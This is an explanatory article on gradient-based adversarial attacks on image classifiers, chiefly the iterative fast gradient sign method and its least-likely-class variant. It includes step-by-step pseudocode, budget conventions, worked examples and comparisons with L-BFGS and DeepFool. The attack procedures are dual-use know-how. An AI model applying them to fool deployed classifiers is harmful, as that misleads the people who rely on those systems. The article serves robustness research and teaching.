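# Iterative fast gradient sign attacks on image classifiers and the least-likely-class variant

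## Classifiers, gradients and small changes to an image

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In a photograph, the change can be a faint grain across the whole picture. The best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), is an altered photograph that still looks like a panda to a person but that the image-recognition network GoogLeNet labels a gibbon. Researchers make such images to measure how easily a classifier misclassifies slightly altered inputs, and the methods that need the least computation use the classifier's gradients.

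Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) published two of these methods in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. Both repeat the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack used in the panda example, and keep the total change within a fixed limit. The basic iterative method changes the pixel values in small steps, each in the direction that makes the correct class less probable. The iterative least-likely-class method changes them to raise the probability of the class that the model ranked last for the original photograph.

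*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a survey by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), lists the names BIM and I-FGSM for the iterative fast gradient sign attack and ILLCM for the least-likely-class variant. The former is also called "iterative gradient sign".

### From pixel values to a loss

A digital colour image is a block of numbers, written here as X. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and the usual 8-bit encoding stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An image 299 pixels wide and 299 high therefore has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers.

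A classifier takes X and returns one score for each class it knows. The raw scores, called logits, can be any real numbers. A function called softmax turns the logits z₁ … z_K into probabilities:

p(k|X) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Each result is positive and together they add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the model's prediction.

Training also needs a single number for how wrong a prediction is. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for an image with one correct label y comes down to

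J(X, y) = −log p(y|X)

with the natural logarithm. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 it is 4.6.

A toy classifier with three classes might give a photograph of a Siberian husky logits of 4 for husky, 2 for Alaskan malamute (a similar sled dog) and −1 for airliner. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006, and J(X, husky) is 0.13. The same formula can be used with a wrong class. J(X, airliner) is 5.13, which measures how far the model is from classifying the image as an airliner, and an attacker can try to reduce it.

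### The gradient with respect to the image

Training computes how the loss changes with each of the model's weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each pixel value of the image X. The result is the gradient ∇_X J(X, y), an array of the same shape as X. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value increases. Kurakin and colleagues omit the weights from their notation because training has already fixed them.

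The attacks rely mostly on the sign of each entry in the gradient. If the entry is positive, brightening that value raises the loss, and if it is negative, darkening the value does. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) similarly describes FGSM as using the gradient to determine whether each pixel should go up or down, then changing all the pixels at once. Its formula has a minus sign where Goodfellow and colleagues have a plus, because it lowers the loss for a class the attacker wants instead of raising the loss for the correct one. Anyone who combines a formula from one paper with a loss from another should check the sign first, since the wrong sign makes the model more accurate.

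The gradient with respect to the pixels is computed through the logits. In *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) give the derivative of the loss with respect to logit z_k as p(k) − q(k), where q(k) is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. For the husky photograph, the three derivatives are −0.124 for husky, +0.118 for malamute and +0.006 for airliner. A step that raises the loss therefore lowers the husky score and raises the others. With no target class chosen, the attack favours malamute, which was already in second place, and weights it about twenty times as heavily as airliner.

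If the label in the formula is airliner, the derivatives become +0.876, +0.118 and −0.994. A step that lowers this loss raises the airliner score sharply and lowers the other scores, mainly the husky score.

Backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes the gradients for training, handles the second part of the chain, from logits back to pixels. It computes all 268,203 entries together, using one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Kurakin and colleagues write that FGSM requires "one call to back-propagation". The naive alternative, changing one pixel value at a time and rerunning the network to measure the change in the loss, would take 268,203 extra runs for one gradient, at about five billion multiply-and-add operations per run for the network in their experiments.

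A gradient describes the slope of the loss only near the point where it was computed. After a large step the loss may slope in a different direction, so iterative attacks take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

### Kinds of attack

An untargeted attack tries to make the model predict any wrong class by raising the loss J(X, y) for the correct label y. A targeted attack tries to make it predict one particular wrong class by lowering the loss for that class. The original basic iterative method is untargeted, and the iterative least-likely-class method is targeted. A targeted attack can miss its class and still cause an error, so interpreting its success rate requires knowing whether it counts all wrong predictions or only predictions of the target class.

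In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, a companion paper on defence, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) call every image an attack produces an adversarial image, whether or not it fools the model. They call those that fool it "misclassified adversarial images", and usually consider only those whose unmodified, or "clean", version the model classified correctly. In stricter usage, only an image that fools the model is an adversarial example. Random noise seldom fools models, which misclassify adversarial examples far more often than noisy images, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change.

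Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack does not. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the terms more broadly in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data, while its black-box attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Few real attackers have the weights of the system they target. White-box tests are still the normal way to evaluate a classifier because, according to NIST, they show how it performs in the worst case. NIST's white-box category also includes knowledge of any defence in place, so a test that ignores the defence does not meet NIST's definition.

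Both iterative attacks need a model's gradients, so they are white-box attacks on that model. They can also be used in a black-box attack on another model by transfer, when an image made to fool the first model also fools the second.

### The budget and its two scales

Without a limit on the change, fooling a classifier would be trivial, since one could swap the photograph for a different one. The limit in this family of attacks is the maximum norm. If X′ is the altered image, the rule is that

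max |X′ᵢ − Xᵢ| ≤ ε

over all pixel values i. The number ε is the budget. It caps the change to each red, green and blue value separately and sets no cap on how many values change. At ε = 16 a value of 100 may end anywhere from 84 to 116, and all 268,203 values may use their full allowance.

Papers state ε on different scales. The two attack papers by Kurakin and colleagues use the 0–255 scale of the stored image. Many later papers divide pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which turns an ε of 16 into 16/255, or about 0.063. Some code rescales images to run from −1 to 1, which makes ε twice as large as on the 0–1 scale.

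| ε on 0–255 | ε on 0–1 | ε on −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 32 | 0.125 | 0.251 |

A budget of "0.063" can thus mean 16 or 8 steps of an 8-bit image. For their panda example, Goodfellow and colleagues give ε as .007, which would be almost two steps on the 0–1 scale. They explain that it equals one step after GoogLeNet converts pixels to real numbers. One step is also the smallest change that an 8-bit file can hold, so saving the image rounds away anything finer.

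Kurakin and colleagues kept ε to 16 or less in most of their experiments because they held that such changes look like slight noise "if perceived at all". They report no test of this with viewers, and later studies suggest that changes well below 16 are often visible. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people each judged whether 50 bird photographs had been tampered with. They did poorly at ε = 1 and 2, but spotted changes of 4 more than half the time and changes of 8 over 80% of the time. These viewers were on the alert, having seen altered examples beforehand, and four in five of the test images were altered.

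How visible a change is depends on its pattern as well as its size. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that people identified 42% of one attack's images as altered at ε = 16, and 27% at ε = 8. In a second test, ten participants had to pick the most altered half of a mixed set, all at ε = 16. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from another. Every image in this test was altered, so it only compares the attacks with each other, but the gap is wide for attacks with the same ε.

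Measurements of the images support this. *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports average structural similarity scores of 0.85 at ε = 8, 0.63 at 16 and 0.47 at 32, where an unchanged image would score 1. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) notes that 16/255 had become the norm for ImageNet and argues that it is too large. In its example, an attack on a model trained for robustness erased the curb beside a bobsled and left faint shapes on the white background.

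Changes of this size can even influence human judgement slightly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, with ε between 2 and 16 and no time limit, and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. People were slightly but consistently more likely to choose the version that an attack had pushed towards that class.

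For ImageNet photographs, a change of 1 or 2 is close to invisible. An attentive viewer may well notice a change of 16, but the subject usually remains easy to recognise. The appropriate budget depends on the dataset. On MNIST, a set of small, nearly black-and-white images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, or about 64 on the 0–255 scale, and people could still read the digits easily.

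### ImageNet and Inception v3

Most of the original experiments used one network and one dataset, the classification part of the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest that began in 2010. The dataset contains photographs from Flickr and image search engines, sorted into 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million for training and 50,000 for validation, or 50 per class (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Attack results normally refer to the validation images.

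Many of the classes are similar to each other. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to make the task finer-grained, and since then 120 of the 1,000 classes have been dog breeds. An untargeted attack can therefore succeed by changing the classifier's prediction from one breed of sled dog to another.

The two usual scores are top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's most probable class matches the label, and top-5 accuracy, the share for which the label is among its five most probable classes. The organisers allowed five guesses because each photograph has only one label but may show several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a model that ranks "apple" first has made no real mistake. Top-5 accuracy is harder for an attacker to lower, since the attack has to push the correct class out of the first five places. Russakovsky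 and colleagues also tried a score that penalised confusing two dog breeds less than calling a dog a container ship, but dropped it because it ranked the contestants in the same order as the simpler scores. An attack can still look very different on the two kinds of score, because top-1 accuracy counts a confusion between two breeds as a full error.

The network is Inception v3, which Szegedy and colleagues at Google introduced in 2015. It takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, has fewer than 25 million weights and ends in a softmax over the 1,000 classes. Szegedy and colleagues report a top-1 error of 21.2% and a top-5 error of 5.6% from a single view of each image. The copy that Kurakin and colleagues trained for their companion paper reached a top-1 accuracy of 78.4% and a top-5 accuracy of 94.0% on clean validation images.

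The network misclassifies about one clean image in five, which affects how to read the results. An attack's reported "success rate" can be either the error rate on all attacked images or the share of correctly classified images that the attack causes the network to misclassify. Suppose an attack lowers top-1 accuracy from 78% to 30%. The first figure is then 70%. The second is 48 out of 78, or 62%, assuming that the attack turns no wrong answers into right ones.

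Inception v3 is also an old network, dating from 2015. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning top-5 error in the contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person, and the classification track then closed. Success rates on Inception v3 are good evidence of how the attacks compare on an undefended model from that time, but weaker evidence of how well they would work on a classifier in use now.

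## From slow optimisation attacks to a single gradient step

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) introduced the first attack on deep image classifiers, along with the term "adversarial examples". The attack runs a numerical optimiser separately for every image and is now called L-BFGS, after that optimiser. A year later, FGSM replaced the optimisation with a single gradient computation, which made the attack somewhat less precise. Iterative attacks fall between the two, and their position depends mostly on how many gradients they compute.

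### The L-BFGS attack

Given a photograph x and a chosen wrong class l, the attack looks for the smallest change r that makes the model predict l. With pixel values on the 0–1 scale, the problem is

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here f gives the predicted class, m is the number of pixel values, and ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The condition on x + r, known as the pixel box, keeps every value within the range of a valid image. The attack searches for the shortest change that works, with no budget ε, whereas FGSM and its iterative versions fix a budget and try to do as much damage as they can within it.

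An optimiser cannot do much with the condition f(x + r) = l, because a predicted label jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues therefore moved the target class into the quantity to be minimised:

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Lowering the loss makes class l more probable, and the constant c sets the price of changing the image. If c is large, the optimiser barely touches the photograph and the label stays as it was. If c is small, the label changes but so does much of the picture. The shortest successful change comes from the largest c at which the model still predicts l. (The paper asks for the minimum c, which looks like a slip. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, restate the aim as the c that gives the closest adversarial example. In their own attack c multiplies the other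 term, so there the smallest workable value is the right one.)

Nobody knows the right c in advance, so the attack needs a line search. It picks a value, solves the minimisation, checks the label, adjusts c and solves again. Each solution takes many gradients, because L-BFGS approaches a minimum step by step, using recent gradients to estimate how the function curves. If a search tried ten values of c and needed 50 gradients for each, one image would take 500 backpropagation passes.

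Szegedy and colleagues reported that the attack found a visually close adversarial example for every sample on every network they studied. They altered randomly chosen photographs so that the network AlexNet classified them as ostriches, with an average distortion of 0.0065, or less than two brightness steps in an 8-bit image. On MNIST, adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel reduced one small network's accuracy on its training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused it no errors.

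Despite the computation it required, L-BFGS was not the most effective attack possible. When Carlini and Wagner reimplemented it and gave it random target classes, it reached the target for all MNIST images but only 83% of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 82% from ImageNet. When it succeeded, its changes to the images were two to ten times as large as those from Carlini and Wagner's own optimisation attack. Szegedy and colleagues had pointed out that the penalty method gives the exact answer only if the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate dips where an optimiser can get stuck, which is not the case for neural networks.

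A few seconds or even minutes hardly matter when attacking a single photograph, but they matter in adversarial training. This method mixes adversarial examples into the data as the model learns, and it constantly needs new ones because every update changes the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that this had been "not practical at the time" because it put a slow constrained optimisation in the inner loop of training. They wanted a method fast enough to run there.

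### Deriving the fast gradient sign method

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇_X J(X, y), and η for the change the attacker adds. Near X, the loss is roughly a linear function of the change:

J(X + η, y) ≈ J(X, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

The attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible while no ηᵢ exceeds ε in size. Because the maximum norm caps each pixel value separately, the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is +ε, and where gᵢ is negative it is −ε. The solution is therefore

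η = ε·sign(g), which gives X_adv = X + ε·sign(∇_X J(X, y))

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

Suppose an image has three values, the gradient of the loss is (0.5, −0.2, 0.01), and ε is 2. The attack changes the values by (+2, −2, +2), for a predicted rise in the loss of 1 + 0.4 + 0.02 = 1.42. A step proportional to the gradient, scaled so that its largest entry is also 2, would be (+2, −0.8, +0.04). Its predicted rise is only about 1.16, because it leaves most of the allowance on the second and third values unused. The formula uses the sign because the attack limits the change to each value separately; if it limited the Euclidean length of the step instead, the proportional step would be the best one.

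FGSM's only approximation is treating the loss as linear in the image. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM still finds the worst possible image within the budget, however large ε is, because the loss depends on the image only through the linear score w·x + b and always rises as that score moves toward the wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

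FGSM uses the gradient at the original image for the full distance ε, so it could easily have failed in a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to work because of a theory about why adversarial examples exist.

### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues had pictured adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets", hard to hit by chance yet close to almost every image, and the usual explanation was that deep networks are extremely non-linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, starting from a single linear unit with weights w. If the attacker adds η to the input, the unit's output becomes

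w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

With η = ε·sign(w), every term of w·η is positive. If there are n weights with average magnitude m, the output grows by εmn. The maximum norm of the change stays at ε regardless of the number of pixels, but its effect on the output grows in proportion to n.

For an image with 268,203 values, an average weight of 0.01 and a change of one 8-bit step (1/255), εmn is about 10.5. In the toy classifier with the husky photograph, the husky and malamute logits differed by 2. Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack because, when every value changes by one step in a random direction, the contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size, the output typically moves by about 0.02.

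The argument explains why even a softmax classifier with no hidden layers is vulnerable, while a theory based on extreme non-linearity does not. Goodfellow and colleagues extended it to deep networks by noting that engineers design these networks to behave fairly linearly, which makes them easier to train. The common ReLU unit, for example, passes positive values through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Maxout networks, which they used for most of their experiments, consist of units that each output the largest of several linear functions.

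Their main results on MNIST used ε = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale. FGSM gave a softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1. This ε is not on the 0–1 scale, because preprocessing had given the pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it does not correspond to 25 or 26 steps of an 8-bit image.

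A single-step attack could succeed for more than one reason, so other experiments test the theory more directly than these error rates do. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST image along the FGSM direction and plotted the network's ten logits against ε. The curves were visibly made of straight pieces, and the wrong predictions held over a wide range of ε, which does not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. They also attacked a radial basis function network, a much less linear model that is confident only near particular points. It misclassified 55.4% of the images, but with an average confidence of 1.2%.

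Goodfellow and colleagues then compared the mistakes the models made on images designed to fool a deep maxout network. When a softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time. For the radial basis function network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. The researchers took this as a sign that linear behaviour explains a good part of the errors that models share, though not all of them.

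### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed that an output change of εmn makes a classifier vulnerable. Both the change and the output itself, w·x, grow with n, as long as the weights and pixels keep the same distributions. The ratio between them, which determines whether the label changes, therefore stays the same.

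To test this, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied n by about 50, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits required changes with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both lengths correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra dimensions had not made the attack any easier.

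Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Every image had random noise in its left half, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise, so changing its answer required turning the black half light or the white half dark, which would change a person's answer too. They call the example "very artificial", but it shows that linearity alone does not produce adversarial examples. Their alternative explanation is that the boundary between two classes can tilt so that it lies very close to the real images, in directions in which those images hardly vary.

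In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) measured how linear MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks are between test images and their misclassified FGSM versions. A ReLU network is exactly linear within small regions of the space of possible images, and its slope changes at the borders between them. Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds every point where a straight line between two images crosses a border. The lines from the test images to their FGSM versions crossed many regions, whereas under the strict version of the linear explanation both ends would lie in the same one.

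FGSM lines crossed more linear pieces than lines in random directions did. For the normally trained network on one of the two datasets, the median FGSM line had 1.36 times as many linear pieces per unit of distance as a random line, but for a quarter of the lines the ratio was 0.99 or less.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also checked whether the slope stayed roughly the same across the borders, since having many borders would then not matter much. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the rest of the line and found an average error of more than 250%. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance, the opposite of what one would expect if vulnerable networks were "too linear".

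This is strong evidence against the assumption as Goodfellow and colleagues first stated it, at least for small networks. FGSM's success can still be explained. The attack uses only the signs of the gradient, and Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that a direction need only have a positive dot product with the gradient to raise the loss. The gradient can therefore give a useful direction even when it is a poor guide to how fast the loss will rise.

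Later proofs give the linear view some support, but only for untrained networks. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves the claim in its title. The step needs to be only about 1/√d as long as the input, where d is the number of values in the input, or about 1/518 as long for a 299 × 299 colour image. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that deeper networks with random weights also have adversarial examples, because the functions they compute are very close to linear. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a gradient step like FGSM's also succeeds on fully connected networks with other kinds of unit. Training changes the weights a great deal, so these proofs don't settle what happens in a trained classifier.

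The cause of adversarial examples is still disputed. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) lists several competing hypotheses and notes that well-known attacks and defences rely on the linear hypothesis despite criticism of it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) write that there is "no widely accepted explanation" and propose one based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. An attacker can slightly activate many interfering features so that their effects on one target feature add up. This is close to the εmn argument, but applied to features instead of pixels.

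Gorton and Lewis found that, in small artificial models, more superposition made a network more vulnerable to attack and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only through an indirect measure. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests that adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, leaving fewer to pack together, but still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open area of research.

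Someone running the attacks doesn't need to settle that question. Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurement matters more to them because it shows how much the gradient can change over one FGSM step.

### DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) described an attack that recomputes the gradient at each step, the year before the basic iterative method appeared. The attack is untargeted and, like L-BFGS, looks for a small change to the image instead of working within a set limit on the size of the change.

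For a linear model with two classes and a score f(x) = w·x + b, the boundary between the classes is where the score is zero, and the shortest way there is straight along w:

r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖₂²

If w is (3, 4) and the score is 10, the shortest change that reaches the boundary is (−1.2, −1.6), which has length 2.

A deep network has curved boundaries, so DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, moves the image to where the boundary would be, and repeats the calculation from there until the label changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to each other class's boundary and moves towards the nearest. Each estimate is the gap between that class's score and the original class's score, divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. Finally, DeepFool lengthens the total change by 2% so that the image is not exactly on the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli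 and colleagues found that fewer than three iterations usually sufficed. However, each iteration needs gradients for several classes, so three iterations take more computation than three FGSM steps.

DeepFool normally measures changes by Euclidean length, but it also has a maximum-norm version. In that version, each update moves every pixel value by the same amount in the direction of a gradient's sign, as FGSM does. DeepFool calculates the step size from the estimated distance to the boundary, whereas in FGSM the user sets it.

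DeepFool's changes were much smaller than FGSM's. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, the average maximum-norm change was 0.10 for DeepFool and 0.26 for FGSM, relative to the largest pixel value. For Network in Network (NIN), a larger convolutional model, on CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.008 and 0.024. The comparison somewhat favours DeepFool, which set the size of the change separately for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave FGSM one ε for the whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images, so images that were easy to fool received a larger change than they needed.

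### What the attacks cost

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also timed the three attacks. The table gives their times per image and an estimate for 10 to 20 gradient-sign steps, obtained by multiplying the FGSM time by the number of steps. That range fits the original iterative attacks, for which Kurakin and colleagues' rule gives 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16.

| Network and dataset | FGSM | 10–20 steps (estimate) | DeepFool | L-BFGS |
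|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20 ms | 200–400 ms | 110 ms | over 4 s |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 10 ms | 100–200 ms | 50 ms | over 2 s |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 180 ms | 1.8–3.6 s | 1,100 ms | over 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 50 ms | 0.5–1 s | 220 ms | over 7 s |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 50 ms | 0.5–1 s | 510 ms | not reported |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 80 ms | 0.8–1.6 s | 800 ms | not reported |

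The MNIST and CIFAR-10 times come from a 2015 MacBook Pro without GPU acceleration, and the ImageNet times from a GTX 750 Ti graphics card. Times within a row are comparable, but those in the last two rows should not be compared with those in other rows. Current hardware would shorten all the times, but the ratios are more likely to hold because they depend mainly on how many gradients each attack computes.

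L-BFGS took at least 140 times as long as FGSM on every network for which the table has both, and more than 270 times as long on NIN. Iterating loses part of that saving. People call the iterative method "fast" in comparison with L-BFGS, which still takes several times as long as ten to twenty steps, and at least 14 times as long on NIN. The iterative method has no speed advantage over DeepFool. On the two ImageNet networks, ten steps take about as long as DeepFool and twenty take about twice as long, and on the smaller networks DeepFool is roughly two to four times as fast.

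The difference adds up over a dataset. At the GoogLeNet speed, one FGSM step on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take a little over an hour, and 20 steps would take about 22 hours. For LeNet on MNIST, making one adversarial example from each of the 60,000 training images would take 20 minutes with FGSM, nearly seven hours with 20 steps, and more than two and a half days with L-BFGS. Training goes through the images many times, so even a factor of 20 would add a lot of time.

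An iterative attack computes more gradients than FGSM but depends much less on the linear approximation. In their companion paper on defence, Kurakin and colleagues note that FGSM takes less computation than L-BFGS but usually succeeds less often, and that iterative methods typically do more harm the longer they run. DeepFool tries to find the smallest successful ε directly, whereas an iterative attack must be run repeatedly with different values of ε to find it, which multiplies the computation again.

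Carlini and Wagner first published *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* in August 2016, a month after the iterative method appeared. In the March 2017 revision, they report that their own attacks ran about 10 times slower than iterative gradient sign, and typically 10 to 100 times slower than other earlier attacks for the Euclidean and maximum norms. Their version of iterative gradient sign searched for the smallest ε that worked, so a single run at a fixed ε would have been even faster.

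Carlini and Wagner declined to give exact times because "an unfair comparison is worse than no comparison". They had written their Euclidean attack to process hundreds of images at once on a GPU, which made it 10 to 100 times faster, but had not done the same for their maximum-norm attack. This programming decision changed the speed by as much as the differences between the attacks. None of the attacks took more than a few minutes per image, which they considered fast enough for any real attacker. When two papers report different speeds for the same attack, it is better to compare the number of gradients computed per image than the number of seconds.

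## Running the basic iterative method step by step

With a single step of size ε, the basic iterative method gives the same image as FGSM, except that it also keeps every pixel value between 0 and 255. The user chooses the budget ε, the step size α and the number of iterations T, and the attack computes T gradients per image.

### The algorithm

Kurakin and colleagues define the method for pixel values from 0 to 255. Below, X is the original image, y its correct label and X_N the altered image after N iterations.

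1. Keep a copy of X and set X₀ = X.
2. Run the current image X_N through the model and compute the gradient ∇_X J(X_N, y) by backpropagation.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss: X′ = X_N + α·sign(∇_X J(X_N, y)).
4. Clip every value to its allowed range: X_{N+1} = min{255, X + ε, max{0, X − ε, X′}}.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T iterations are complete, then classify X_T to see whether the attack worked.

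The inner part of the clipping formula raises any value below 0 or below X − ε, and the outer part lowers any value above 255 or above X + ε. With ε = 16, a pixel value that starts at 250 must stay between 234 and 255, so it can increase by at most 5 but decrease by up to 16.

The limits X − ε and X + ε keep the change to each pixel within the allowed size, while 0 and 255 keep the result a valid image. In their companion paper, Kurakin and colleagues define clipping using only X − ε and X + ε. Code that follows that definition can turn a value of 250 into 266, which an 8-bit image can't store.

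Step 4 has to clip around the original image. If the code clips around X_N instead, the allowed range moves along with the image, and 20 steps of size 1 can change a value by 20 even though the budget is 16. If the code clips only once, after the last iteration, the attack computes some of its gradients at images outside the budget, and a value that has gone five steps past the limit needs five steps in the opposite direction to return to it.

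### Step size and number of iterations

Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1, so each iteration changes a pixel value by one brightness step. They ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) iterations, which is 1.25ε up to ε = 16 and ε + 4 beyond that. This gives 5 iterations at ε = 4, 10 at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. The formula gives 2.5 at ε = 2, so code that uses it has to round. Torchattacks, an attack library for PyTorch, rounds down to 2.

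Kurakin and colleagues describe the rule as a heuristic. They wanted enough iterations for the image to reach the edge of the budget, but few enough to keep the computation manageable. They do not claim that the loss has stopped rising after that many iterations.

Each iteration changes a pixel value by at most α, so T iterations change it by at most αT, and a change of ε takes at least ε/α iterations. With α = 1 and ε = 16, for example, 10 iterations can't change any value by more than 10. The attack then tests the classifier at a budget of 10, even if the report gives ε as 16.

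Another common choice is to fix the number of iterations T first and set the step size α to ε/T. With ε = 16 and T = 10, each step is 1.6. The amount of computation is then the same for every ε, but a pixel value changes by the full ε only if its gradient has the same sign at every iteration.

### A worked example with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, both far enough from 0 and 255 for those limits not to matter. The attack changes them by a and b, the budget is ε = 4, and the loss rises by

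2a + b − 0.75ab

Raising either value alone increases the loss, but the last term offsets the gain when both are raised. The gradient is (2 − 0.75b, 1 − 0.75a), which is (2, 1) at the original image. Both entries are positive, so FGSM moves straight to (4, 4). The linear approximation predicts a gain of 8 + 4 = 12, but the actual gain is 8 + 4 − 12 = 0.

The basic iterative method with α = 1 takes this path:

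| Iteration | Gradient before the step | (a, b) after clipping | Gain in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 2.25 |
| 2 | (1.25, 0.25) | (2, 2) | 3 |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.5) | (3, 1) | 4.75 |
| 4 | (1.25, −1.25) | (4, 0) | 8 |
| 5 | (2, −2) | (4, −1) | 10 |
| 6 | (2.75, −2) | (4, −2) | 12 |
| 7 | (3.5, −2) | (4, −3) | 14 |
| 8 | (4.25, −2) | (4, −4) | 16 |

After two iterations, the second entry of the gradient turns negative and b starts to fall. An attack that kept using the first gradient would continue to (4, 4) and gain nothing, however small its steps. From the fifth iteration on, each step takes a to 5 and the clip returns it to 4.

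Under the original rule, the attack runs for five iterations at ε = 4 and stops at a gain of 10. Three more iterations raise the gain to 16, the highest value within the budget. The second pixel needs these extra iterations because its first two steps went the wrong way. In general, a value that first takes k steps in the wrong direction needs ε/α + 2k iterations to reach the opposite edge, or 4 + 4 = 8 in this example. The original rule leaves one spare iteration at ε = 4, which is too few to make up for a wrong step. It leaves two at ε = 8, enough for one wrong step, and four at ε = 16, enough for two.

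With α = ε/T, a coordinate can reach the edge of the ε-ball only if all T steps move it in the same direction. Four steps of size 1 end at (4, 0), with a gain of 8. Using more, smaller steps helps only a little because the total distance stays the same. As T grows, the end point approaches (4, −1.33) and the gain approaches 10.7. Reaching a gain of 16 requires a larger αT.

Extra iterations also strengthened the attack on a real network. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier they had trained to resist such attacks, using ε = 8 and steps of 2. The classifier's accuracy was 50.0% after 7 iterations and 45.8% after 20, although seven steps of 2 were already more than enough to reach the limit of 8.

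### Why each step uses the sign

Each step uses the sign of the gradient for the same reason as FGSM, with α in place of ε. The signed step is the direction of steepest ascent when step size is measured in the maximum norm.

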